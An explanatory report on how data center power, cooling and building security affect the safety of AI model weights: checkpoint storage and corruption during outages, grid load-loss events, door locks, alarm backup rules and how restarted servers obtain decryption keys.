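# Power, Cooling and the Security of AI Model Parameters in Data Centers

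## Where model parameters are kept and what power and cooling do for them

Training an AI model means adjusting a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model gives useful outputs. These numbers hold most of what a developer has paid for. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished parameters avoids that cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret, and the parameters themselves may reveal it.

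Unlike many of a developer's other secrets, model parameters are stored in specific places, on particular chips and drives in data centers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which spreads through source code, documents and people's heads. Data centers must supply the machines that hold the parameters with electricity and remove their heat. The power and cooling equipment, or plant, can harm the parameters when it fails and can give an intruder a way to reach them.

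### How large the parameters are

Developers usually store a finished model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, so one trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes (TB). *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) reports that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, takes up 329 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes), close to the 328 GiB expected at 2 bytes per parameter. Some developers now use 8-bit numbers, which halve the size.

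A model still in training takes far more space. Training software regularly writes a checkpoint, a saved copy from which the run can resume after a fault. The checkpoint has to include the internal state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. For a common recipe built on the Adam optimizer, *TierCheck* (2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit copy that the chips compute with;
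- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy, because very small updates would round to zero in 16 bits;
- 4 bytes for a running average of the parameter's recent gradients (a gradient gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error);
- 4 bytes for a running average of the squares of those gradients.

A trillion-parameter checkpoint is thus about 14 TB, or 14 bytes per parameter. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives a matching ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, and warns that a run resumed without the optimizer state can show large spikes or noisy updates. The 14-byte figure assumes the Adam optimizer. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) explains that Muon, another optimizer, keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. That would reduce the count to 10 bytes if nothing else changed. The extra bytes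 make little difference to security, because anyone who steals a full checkpoint also gets the model.

### From the chip to the backup copy

A large model in training exists in several places at once. The working copy is in the accelerators, the chips (GPUs, or Google's TPUs) that train and run models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the high-bandwidth memory that holds this copy. Manufacturers build stacks of this memory into the same package as the accelerator because the chip must often reload the parameters for each word fragment it produces. The memory keeps its contents only while it has power. No single GPU has room for 2 TB of parameters, so software splits the model among many. Spread evenly over a rack of 72 accelerators, the parameters take up about 28 GB per chip,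 and the full training state takes up about 194 GB.

Model parameters also pass through host memory, the ordinary memory attached to each server's main processor. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) lists three steps that each accelerator's share of a checkpoint must go through: software stages the data, converts it into a file format, and writes it to lasting storage. The data is often staged in host memory, which also loses its contents without power.

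Flash drives inside or near the servers are the first place where the parameters survive a power outage. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* describes a layout in which each group of racks writes checkpoints to its own flash storage at full speed, then copies them to more distant storage. Until the copying finishes, the newest checkpoint exists only near the accelerators that produced it.

The parameter store consists of the storage systems that hold checkpoints and finished models for the whole facility. Some of it runs parallel file systems, which spread each file over many machines so that thousands of chips can read at once. Much of it is object storage, which has no folders and supports little more than "put" and "get" in exchange for scale and durability. AMD sorts storage by speed and cost, with flash for active checkpoints, hard disks for intermediate data, and object storage or tape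 for archives.

The last copy is the off-site backup. AMD's guide includes a "global tier" for archives, either centralized or in a cloud. A central archive in the same building as the other copies is not off-site, because one fire or flood could destroy them all.

### What the power equipment does

Electricity passes through a series of components on its way to the accelerators, and AMD's guide covers most of them.

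- The grid delivers power at medium voltage, between 4.16 and 34.5 kilovolts, or at 230 to 500 kilovolts where a very large site has its own substation.
- Switchgear, an assembly of breakers and switches, receives the incoming supply and disconnects circuits that develop a fault.
- Transformers lower the voltage to a level the data hall can use, such as 415 volts.
- Generators, usually diesel or gas, replace the grid during long outages.
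- An automatic transfer switch moves the load from one source to the other.
- An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics, carries its load until the generators have started.
- Distribution equipment, chiefly overhead metal conductors (busways) and power distribution units, takes the current to each row and rack.
- Power shelves in the newer rack designs convert it to direct current at about 48 volts for the servers.

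Operators duplicate many of these parts, with one spare unit or a complete second set, but the protection is still uneven. AMD advises operators to give UPS protection only to core systems, meaning network switches, storage and the machines that manage the cluster. In a facility that follows this advice, the parameter store runs on batteries during an outage, while the accelerators depend on whatever other batteries or capacitors the operator has installed. The copies in accelerator memory, which need power most, may therefore have the least backup.

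### What the cooling equipment does

Almost all the electricity that enters a rack turns into heat. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, reports that AI racks have grown from about 120 kilowatts to several hundred, and that megawatt racks are coming soon. Air alone can cool a rack of up to roughly 40 kilowatts, so above that designers bring liquid to the chip.

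The chip heats a cold plate, a metal block with channels through which liquid flows. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps that liquid around the racks and transfers its heat through an exchanger to the building's water loop. In designs that need cold water, chillers cool that loop, working like large refrigerators. Outside, cooling towers or dry coolers (big radiators with fans) release the heat into the air. Some recent systems accept water as warm as 45 °C and return it at up to 65 °C, so in many climates they can run without chillers. AMD estimates that cold plates remove only 60 to 80 percent of a rack's heat, so fans and air conditioners must remove the rest.

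Pumps, fans and compressors run on electricity, so a power failure also stops cooling unless the backup supply covers them. The processors, in turn, depend on cooling. ASHRAE notes that the system may slow them down to prevent damage if the outside air is too hot for the dry coolers.

### The computers that run the plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as chillers, pumps and switchgear. Much of what they do is simple feedback. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an air conditioner whose controller compares the hall's temperature with a set value and adjusts the cooling to close the gap. Management software above the controllers collects readings and shows operators the state of the building.

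Plant controls and servers are increasingly connected through the same systems. AMD recommends one central control system that gathers data from power distribution units, cooling loops and servers, and that can shift computing work according to the power and cooling available. Each server board carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that reports temperature, power draw and fan speed even when the server is off. Guo and Tomlinson point out that a BMC can also restart the server, change its startup settings and install firmware. A device that the plant uses as a sensor therefore has extensive control over the machine that holds the parameters.

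NIST has not yet published an analysis of how power and cooling overlap with the security of model parameters. Guo and Tomlinson cover the computing environment and leave power and cooling controls to a separate effort, noting only that attacks on them could cause a denial of service.

### What protection means

Security engineers divide data protection into three properties. For model parameters, confidentiality means that only authorized people and systems can read or copy them. Integrity means that the parameters have not changed since training, except through authorized updates. Availability means that the owner can load and run the model when needed.

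Confidentiality, integrity and availability fail in different ways. A breach of confidentiality is permanent, because nobody can recall a leaked copy. An integrity failure can go unnoticed. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip makes arithmetic errors, and research in which deliberately disturbing GPU memory sharply lowered a model's accuracy. A loss of availability is immediately obvious, and a good backup fixes it.

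Each extra backup copy improves availability but gives a thief another target, and RAND lists less secure additional copies among the ways to steal a model. RAND's 2024 study dealt only with theft and set integrity and availability aside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft standard for the most heavily defended facilities, names confidentiality, integrity and availability as objectives. A study of power and cooling needs to consider all three, because faults in these systems most often cause interruption or damage rather than theft.

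### Encryption and the key

Encryption at rest protects stored copies of the model parameters. Software scrambles the file with a secret key, and without the key the result is indistinguishable from random data, so a thief who pulls a drive from a rack gets nothing usable.

The key then matters as much as the file. A typical key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes, against 2 TB for the model. If every copy of the key is lost, so is the model. A thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key to read it. RAND counts the size of frontier models as a help to defenders, because large transfers are easier to notice and block, but a key is too small to offer that help. The key therefore needs its own backups and protection, and the machines that hold it need reliable power. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve sensitive operations on such keys.

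Encryption at rest stops protecting model parameters at the accelerator, which has to compute with them unencrypted. The draft standard therefore calls for tamper protection around the processor cores and memory where data is unencrypted during computation. Confidential computing reduces the exposure by using hardware to isolate the data, so that neither the server's operating system nor the staff who run the server can read it. The parameters must still be unencrypted somewhere inside the chip.

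### RAND's five security levels

How much of this protection a developer needs depends on the attacker. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, based on the strongest attacker that a system at each level could probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

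Key handling requirements get stricter at higher levels, from best-effort encryption at SL1 to a key management system at SL2 and, at SL5, a ban on any alternative way to recover a key. Building equipment is first covered at SL3, where RAND wants the whole supply chain secured, including the air conditioners. RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed increasingly about the higher ones, and a few thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues aim to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. There is little public evidence of which levels laboratories have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but said this was not publicly stated anywhere.

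### How the plant can affect parameters

Trouble in the plant can reach the parameters by five routes.

1. Lost or damaged data. An outage erases whatever is in accelerator and host memory and can interrupt a checkpoint halfway through; AMD warns that even brief outages can corrupt checkpoints. Heat, water and fire threaten the drives themselves. Availability and integrity suffer.
2. Weakened guarding. Door locks, cameras, alarms and key servers need electricity like everything else. An attacker may find a facility easier to enter, or its staff readier to skip a check, during an emergency. Here the loss is of confidentiality.
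3. Network access. Plant controllers and BMCs are computers on networks. Wherever an operator has connected those networks to the servers, someone who takes over a pump controller has a starting point for an attack on any of the three properties.
4. Leaked signals. Power draw, heat and sound all vary with the work a chip is doing, so a person who measures them may learn something about the computation. RAND includes such side channels among its routes to theft, but its experts differed widely on how feasible they are.
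5. Physical access. Pumps, filters and breakers need maintenance, which brings outside technicians close to the racks, and pipes and cables need openings in the walls. The draft SL5 standard has rules for both.

The first route requires no attacker, and any facility can expect to encounter it. The other four require an attacker, and the skill needed ranges from following a technician through a door to inferring a computation from measurements of a power line.

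Distance helps against most of these risks, but only for stored copies. An operator can keep an encrypted checkpoint in another building or region, away from the transformers and coolant pipes of the training hall. A running copy cannot be separated in this way because its memory is in the same package as the processor. Designers are also pushing processors closer together. ASHRAE describes clusters packed within about a meter of copper cabling because short links make them faster. The parameters in use, which are unencrypted inside the chips, therefore have to be where power and heat are most concentrated.

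## How a power failure damages or destroys parameters

A power failure erases the parameters in accelerator and host memory, but the copies in storage normally survive. A training run therefore usually has to restart from its last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. The model itself is lost only if every stored copy, or every copy of the key needed to decrypt them, is lost. A power cut can contribute to that loss by damaging a checkpoint while software is writing it.

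### The sequence of an outage

Many grid disturbances last only milliseconds. A short circuit on a transmission line, called a fault, lowers the voltage for nearby customers until breakers disconnect the line. The *Incident Review* from NERC, the corporation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes six faults on one line on an evening in July 2024. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

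If the voltage stays down, a data center with full backup goes through five steps.

1. The voltage sags. The servers' power supplies hold enough charge to bridge only a small fraction of a second.
2. The UPS switches the load to its batteries. If the grid recovers within milliseconds, the load goes back to it and the servers run on undisturbed.
3. The generators start. Operators do not size the batteries to last much longer than this takes.
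4. The transfer switch connects the generators, which then feed the UPS.
5. The load returns to the grid once the supply is steady. In some designs, staff have to switch it back by hand.

NERC describes central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts and units of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the racks. A rotary UPS stores energy in a flywheel instead of a battery, and its diesel engine has to start before the flywheel runs down.

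If the UPS fails, the servers stop almost at once, even if the generators work, because nothing powers the servers while the generators start. If a generator does not start or the transfer switch sticks, the servers run until the batteries are empty. Training software could use that time to write a last checkpoint, since some training systems can save in well under a minute. This works only if the UPS can alert the software and the network and storage also have power.

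*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports results from the Uptime Institute's yearly survey of data center operators. UPS failures were the most common cause of major power-related outages over the past three years, named by 39 percent of respondents, followed by failures of transfer switches and generators. Human error often causes these failures, for example when someone makes a mistake while testing or maintaining a UPS or generator.

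Power was the primary cause of 45 percent of operators' most recent impactful outages in Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, down from 54 percent a year earlier. The fall may be partly chance, because only 96 operators answered the question and the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Uptime's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* found that fewer operators had suffered an impactful outage in the past three years, but one outage in ten was still serious or severe.

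These surveys cover data centers of all kinds. Donnellan and colleagues caution that nobody yet understands well how often AI training sites fail, or why. Developers built some large sites quickly, on designs like those used for cryptocurrency mining, with relatively little backup, though more recent sites seem to have more.

### Accelerators without backup power

At least one major operator has gone further than AMD's advice to reserve UPS protection for core systems. Microsoft announced in *Infinite scale* (2025) that the Fairwater data center near Atlanta would do without on-site generators, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution for its GPUs. Dual-corded equipment has two power cords on separate supply paths, so it keeps running if one path fails. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates the site's computing load at 636 megawatts.

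Microsoft chose the location for its reliable grid supply and expects "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means power is available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, while three nines allows almost nine hours. For a training run, the number of interruptions can matter more than their total length, because even a one-minute outage sends the run back to a checkpoint.

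The GPUs are the only equipment that Microsoft says has no backup power. Glenn K. Lockwood, whose website documents the design, says Fairwater sites keep storage and ordinary servers in a separate, air-cooled building. That building may well have conventional backup power, but neither he nor Microsoft says so. The evidence that AI halls give accelerators less backup than storage is therefore one manufacturer's recommendation and one very large site where the accelerators have almost no backup, neither of which shows how common the practice is.

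### How much work an outage destroys

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that a failure destroys, but saving them takes time away from training. The best interval depends on two quantities: the time δ for which each checkpoint stops training, and the mean time M between failures. If the interval between checkpoints is T, saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the time. A failure can come at any point in the interval, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, as *GoCkpt* (2025) explains. Repeating that work takes up a fraction T/2M. The total is smallest when the two fractions are equal, which gives the Young–Daly formula:

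T = √(2δM)

If a checkpoint takes 60 seconds and failures come three hours apart, the best interval between checkpoints is about 19 minutes, and the average failure destroys 9.5 minutes of work. On 100,000 accelerators, that is about 15,800 accelerator-hours. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work each take about 5 percent of the time.

Three hours between failures is optimistic for so many chips. *Checkmate* (2025) uses the rate Meta reported from training Llama 3, two failures per 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs fails about every three hours and a cluster of 100,000 about every 30 minutes. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements showing that, for jobs on more than 32 GPUs, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. The table applies the formula to several cases.

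| Accelerators | Time between failures | Checkpoint time | Best interval | Average loss per failure | Accelerator-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 60 s | 19 min | 9.5 min | 2,600 |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 60 s | 19 min | 9.5 min | 15,800 |
| 100,000 | 30 min | 60 s | 7.7 min | 3.9 min | 6,500 |
| 100,000 | 30 min | 15 s | 3.9 min | 1.9 min | 3,200 |

If failures occur every 30 minutes and each checkpoint takes 60 seconds, each failure loses less work, but the cluster spends about a quarter of its time saving or repeating work. Cutting the checkpoint time to 15 seconds halves that fraction. The formula also leaves out the time needed to restart, which does not depend on the interval between checkpoints. *SPARe* argues that in very large clusters restarts can become the main source of downtime, and that operators should then choose the interval that minimizes total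 downtime.

In practice, the interval between checkpoints varies widely. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes a system built by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports saves every five minutes, each finished within seconds. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives an equivalent formula and reports saves every 48 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines a run on 504 GPUs with 18-second saves and 56.2 hours between failures. The formula gives an interval of about 45 minutes for this run, but during one stage the operators saved only every 2.2 hours. The run stopped abnormally 23 times and lost an average of 0.98 hours each time. When operators stopped the run themselves, they often did so just after a checkpoint and lost a few minutes. They cannot time a power failure this way, and unexpected failures in this run could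 lose two to three hours.

A site-wide outage can also destroy more work than the formula predicts. Some systems keep frequent checkpoints in the memory of the same server or a neighboring one for quick reloading. This works well when a single server fails, but a power cut to the whole hall erases these checkpoints along with the working copy. *TierCheck* notes that recovery then depends on remote persistent storage. A run that saves to memory every minute but to storage only every hour could lose an hour of work.

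Even so, losing some progress is minor compared with losing the model. *Checkmate* simulates a 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs, or about 21 million GPU-hours. The average failure in the first row of the table loses 2,600 GPU-hours, about 0.01 percent of the total. Without a usable checkpoint, the developer would have to repeat all 21 million.

### When the power fails during a save

A checkpoint is usable only if all its parts come from the same training step, and a power cut can leave them only partly updated. The problem starts in the accelerators' memory. Each training step has a compute phase, in which the parameters stay fixed, and an update phase, in which the software overwrites them. *Leto* (2026) shows that a failure during the update can leave the parameters inconsistent even if no memory loses its contents, because some have been updated and others have not. This matters most when a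 fault cuts power to some racks but not others, and the machines that still have power try to continue training. In *Leto*'s design, each machine returns to its state before the update, and then all of them repeat the step.

To work faster, a drive may report data as saved when it has only reached the drive's cache, a small memory that may need power to keep its contents. If the power fails before the drive moves the data to flash or disk, part of the file can be missing even though the drive confirmed the save. Drives may also write data in a different order than it arrived, so a later piece of the file can survive when an earlier one does not.

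Large models make partial saves more likely because so many machines take part. Thousands of accelerators each save their own share of the model, and *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) warns that the failure of any one worker, meaning one of the processes doing the saving, can corrupt the whole checkpoint. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) puts this into a formula. If a checkpoint has K separate pieces and each reaches storage with probability q, the chance that only some of them arrive is:

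1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K

The subtracted terms are the chance that every piece arrives and the chance that none does. With 1,000 pieces and a success rate of 99.9 percent for each, the chance of a partial checkpoint is about 63 percent. The formula assumes that pieces fail independently, which is not true of a power cut. But a power cut during a save also leaves a partial checkpoint, since some machines have finished writing and others have not.

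If a damaged checkpoint fails to load, operators can go back to an earlier one. A damaged checkpoint that loads normally is more dangerous. It might combine new parameters with the optimizer state from the previous save, so that the next update no longer follows the training algorithm. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, training could then become unstable later, or the model could get worse without obvious signs.

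### How engineers keep checkpoints intact

Engineers try to design each save so that a power failure leaves either a complete new checkpoint or the previous one.

1. The software takes a snapshot of the parameters at a single moment. *Check-N-Run* (2020), an early system for recommendation models, paused training while it copied the parameters to host memory. On 128 GPUs the pause lasted less than seven seconds, and training continued while the slower write to storage took place.
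2. Each machine writes its share under a temporary name, leaving the previous checkpoint untouched.
3. The software tells the drives to empty their caches and waits for confirmation. Drives with built-in capacitors are safer here, because the capacitors store enough energy to finish writing the cache after the power fails.
4. The software calculates a checksum for each file, a short number that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes. It lists all the files and checksums in a manifest.
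5. Once every machine has finished, the software renames the checkpoint to its final name. A file system can make a rename a single step that either happens or does not. Many object stores have no such operation, so the software can upload the manifest last and treat any checkpoint without one as incomplete.
6. Only then does the software delete an old checkpoint.

*Failure Tolerant Training with Persistent Memory Disaggregation over CXL* (2023) describes hardware that sets a completion flag once the new checkpoint's data is in permanent storage, and deletes the previous checkpoint only after the flag is set.

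Waiting for every machine takes time. *ByteCheckpoint* measured stalls of about 20 seconds per save on roughly 10,000 GPUs with the standard method. It removed them by arranging the messages between machines in a tree and running the integrity checks in the background.

Checksums catch accidental damage, but an intruder who alters a file can calculate a new checksum. A digital signature on the manifest prevents this, because nobody can produce a valid signature without the developer's private key. The signature also shows whether someone has removed a file or swapped in one from another checkpoint, provided the loading software checks the whole manifest.

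Checksums and signatures cannot detect parameters that were already wrong before the save. Silent data corruption can cause such errors, and *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) cites a report that Google saw it every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models. Operators can recover by keeping earlier checkpoints, including some old enough to predate an error that took time to notice. Keeping all of them is rarely practical, since a trillion-parameter run that saves 14 TB every 19 minutes writes about a petabyte a day.

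### How training strains its own power supply

Training can also strain the equipment that supplies its power. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, presents power readings from a large training job. In each step, all the GPUs compute at the same time, close to their maximum power. Their power draw can then fall almost to idle while they exchange results. Writing a checkpoint causes a similar drop. In a big enough cluster, the site's demand can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts.

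The frequency of these swings matters as well as their size. Most of the variation in the measured job fell between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). Parts of the grid have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of them can cause a growing oscillation. Long transmission lines respond below about 1 hertz, and neighboring power plants can oscillate against each other between 1 and 2.5 hertz. Choukse and colleagues also warn of broken turbine shafts, but they put the natural frequencies of shafts at about 7 hertz and above, higher than most of the variation they measured. By their figures, the load is more likely to cause oscillations in transmission lines and between neighboring plants than in shafts.

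They compare three remedies.

- Software can give the GPUs filler work during pauses. A prototype called Firefly slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it took up considerable processor time, and a fault in the filler work could crash the training job.
- The GPU can keep its own power draw above a set minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. Some variation remains, because 90 percent is the highest setting and brief peaks reach 110 percent. A 100-megawatt job could therefore still swing by 20 megawatts, too much for a utility that allows only 10.
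- Energy storage in the racks can charge during pauses and discharge during computation. It wastes little energy, but covering the start and end of a whole run would take large and expensive units.

The paper recommends combining GPU-level smoothing with energy storage in the racks, backed by a monitoring system that detects dangerous frequencies. If gentler measures fail, that system may cut power to some circuits. The accelerators on those circuits then lose power as they would in any other power failure, and the job needs a recent checkpoint to recover.

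Power plants also have difficulty following changes in demand. NVIDIA says generation can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase. When a large load suddenly disappears, the surplus power raises the grid's voltage and frequency.

### When many data centers leave the grid at once

The six faults of July 2024 caused a sudden loss of this kind in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. After a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line, automatic controls kept reconnecting the line to test whether the fault had cleared, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage.

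Many data centers count voltage dips. NERC found that they typically move to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay on it until staff switch back by hand. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centers. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reported that 60 sites were involved and that grid operators had to cut generation quickly. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer on another loss, of 1.8 gigawatts, in February 2025.

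A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, told members of PJM, the regional grid operator, that about 3,800 megawatts of load had moved to backup power, the most PJM had ever seen. Dominion, the local utility, preliminarily traced the event to a conductor that pulled free of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. About 2,970 megawatts disconnected first, which raised the grid's voltage, and Wharton reports that the high voltage then caused more data centers to disconnect. Demand in Dominion's area fell by 22 percent in about a minute. Data centers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

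The accounts of these events cover the effect on the grid, but not whether any servers lost power. Transferring to backup is meant to protect the servers, and it may have worked everywhere, but it makes dozens of sites depend on their batteries and generators at the same time. Two copies of a model in separate buildings in the same region are not independent in such an event, even if each building has its own backup. In a hall without UPS or generators, a dip of 50 milliseconds may be enough to stop the accelerators.

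Data center owners protect their servers by disconnecting from the grid early, but grid operators need large loads to stay connected through short dips, an ability called ride-through. NERC has to file its first standards for large computing loads with the US energy regulator by December 31, 2026. They will cover connection requirements and data on how sites behave in a disturbance, but not minimum ride-through. PJM expects that to become part of a standard in 2027.

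## Keeping parameters secret during and after a power failure

A power failure can help a thief steal model parameters even if every checkpoint survives intact. It can disable locks and alarms, and memory chips do not always lose their contents immediately. When the power returns, the servers need the keys to their encrypted storage before they can load the model again. An intruder who controls a server then may also get the keys.

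### Security equipment that needs electricity

An outage can disable locks, badge readers, cameras, motion sensors and the lines that carry alarms to the guards. A failed badge reader mostly keeps authorized staff out, while a failed camera or motion sensor lets an intruder move about unobserved. If only the alarm line fails, the sensors may detect an intruder without alerting the guards. Backup power therefore has to cover all of this equipment and whatever supplies its power. For example, a camera powered through a network switch stops working when the switch does, even if the video recorder has a good battery.

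Thiergart and colleagues base the physical security in their draft SL5 standard on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US government's rules for rooms that hold highly sensitive intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* details the construction and alarm requirements. Version 1.5.1, issued in 2021, does not allow an electronic access system, such as a badge reader, to secure an empty room. When the last person leaves, staff must arm the alarm and close a high-security combination lock. Data halls run around the clock but are often empty, so the rule would apply to them much of the time.

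### Doors that lock from outside and open from inside

iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) defines two types of electric lock by what happens when the power fails. A fail-safe lock, where "safe" refers to people rather than property, needs power to stay locked, so it unlocks in an outage, while a fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked.

Fire rules do not generally require fail-safe locks on exits, though iDigHardware says many people believe they do. The terms "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" usually describe only whether the outside of the door is unlocked or locked when the power fails. On most doors, the inside handle works mechanically and lets people out with or without power.

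The US workplace rule on exits, *29 CFR 1910.36* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), requires that employees can always open an exit door from inside without keys, tools or special knowledge. It also bans any device whose failure could block the exit, but permits a panic bar on a door that locks only from outside. According to J. J. Keller's *Exit strategy*, the workplace safety regulator OSHA objects even to a button that people must press before the panic bar works, because they might not find it in a smoke-filled room.

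A door with a fail-secure lock on the outside and a mechanical panic bar on the inside satisfies both fire rules and security needs. The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* requires emergency exits to have doors that nobody can open from outside and an alarm that is active day and night and sounds at the door.

Electromagnetic locks are a poor choice for a room that holds parameters. They hold the door with a powered magnet, and Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* explains that they have to unlock when the power fails, so the door then opens from both sides. Stairwell doors are another weak point. Building codes generally require that people can leave a smoky staircase through the doors to other floors, so the electric locks on the stairwell side must be fail-safe. During an outage, anyone on the stairs can then walk onto those floors, so a data hall there needs a second, fail-secure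 door.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want a vestibule, a small space with two interlocking doors, at every entry to and exit from a Red Zone, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. If the interlock stays engaged when the power fails, it could trap people inside and break the exit rule, but if it releases both doors in both directions, intruders can get in. The interlock therefore has to release only for people leaving, or the room needs a separate exit-only door.

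### Backup power and response times for alarms

The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* requires 24 hours of backup power for intrusion alarms, from batteries, a UPS, generators or a combination. That is far longer than a UPS normally powers the servers. For secure rooms, the US Defense Department's *Traditional Security Checklist* (STIG Viewer, 2025) requires at least eight hours. ATO Pathways' *Vault/Secure Room Storage Standards* explains that such rules are needed because an alarm or entry system that malfunctions for lack of power could allow an undetected breach.

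The switch to backup power must not set off the alarm. Otherwise every voltage dip would send guards to an empty room, and they might learn to ignore the alarm. The specification allows each alarm zone one false alarm in 30 days, including those caused by electrical disturbances. The guard station must still receive a notice when the power source changes. If the alarm reports over a computer network, staff must also test that network's backup supply.

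Required response times depend on whether the room uses closed or open storage. In closed storage, staff lock secret material in approved safes before leaving the room unattended, while in open storage they can leave it accessible in the room.

| Requirement | ICD 705 specification | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Response, closed storage | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Response, open storage with layered security around the room | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
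| Response, open storage without it | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The draft is stricter than its source for open storage behind other layers of security, such as a guarded compound. A running model resembles open storage, because nobody can put a rack of working accelerators in a safe. These times cover only the guards' arrival. The guards then secure the site until someone with the right clearance comes to inspect the room and reset the alarm. The default limit for this is 60 minutes.

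If the alarm stops working altogether, cleared staff must occupy the room until the system works again, or guards must watch the room's whole perimeter. A technician must begin repairs within four hours.

Anyone building to these rules now should check the figures in the current edition. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes a 2025 update as the largest change to the standards in 15 years, with significant additions on radio and electromagnetic threats. According to SIA (2026), a trade association for security companies, every SCIF in the United States must meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028.

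### How a restarted server gets its keys

After an outage, the servers have to read encrypted files, but the keys are no longer in their memory. Operators commonly encrypt each file's key with a second key that stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses keys. The key service, which is the software that controls the module, requires evidence that nobody has altered the server before the module decrypts a file key. A typical restart has six steps.

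1. A small program fixed in the server's hardware starts first. It checks the digital signature on the next piece of software and runs that software only if the signature is valid.
2. At each stage, the server records a cryptographic fingerprint, or measurement, of what it is about to run.
3. The key service sends the server a new random number. A security chip signs this number together with the measurements. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old answer.
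4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list.
5. If they match, the HSM decrypts the file key and encrypts it again so that only this machine can read it.
6. The machine loads the parameters and decrypts them.

Steps 2 to 4 are called remote attestation. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to perform attestation itself, so that the parameters stay safe even if someone has taken over its server. Their control *SC 8.1* also requires the accelerator to block the server's access to its memory before it decrypts anything. Current products do not fully meet these demands. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, and commercial vendors do not plan for physical attacks.

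Attestation shows which software a machine started, but not who pressed the power button or whether that person was allowed in the building.

### Automatic release or human approval

The fastest policy is to release the key automatically to any server that passes the checks. Large clusters need something like this for everyday faults, because a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that has a failure every 30 minutes cannot wait for a person to approve each release.

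With automatic release, however, anyone who can restart an approved server can make it fetch its key. The risk is greatest when a chip inside the server stores the key. A thief who takes the server and its drives can then start them somewhere else, and the drives will unlock automatically. The thief still has to break into the running system, but has plenty of time, and the key is now in memory. A separate key service in the guarded area prevents this, because a stolen server cannot reach it. The service does not stop an intruder already inside the area, or one who controls a BMC and can restart the server remotely.

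The alternative is to require approval for the release from several custodians, each with their own token or password. A single intruder or dishonest employee then gains nothing from a restart, but the servers have to wait for the approvals. If 100,000 accelerators sit idle for half an hour, the operator loses 50,000 accelerator-hours, more than three times the work that an average failure destroys in a cluster of that size.

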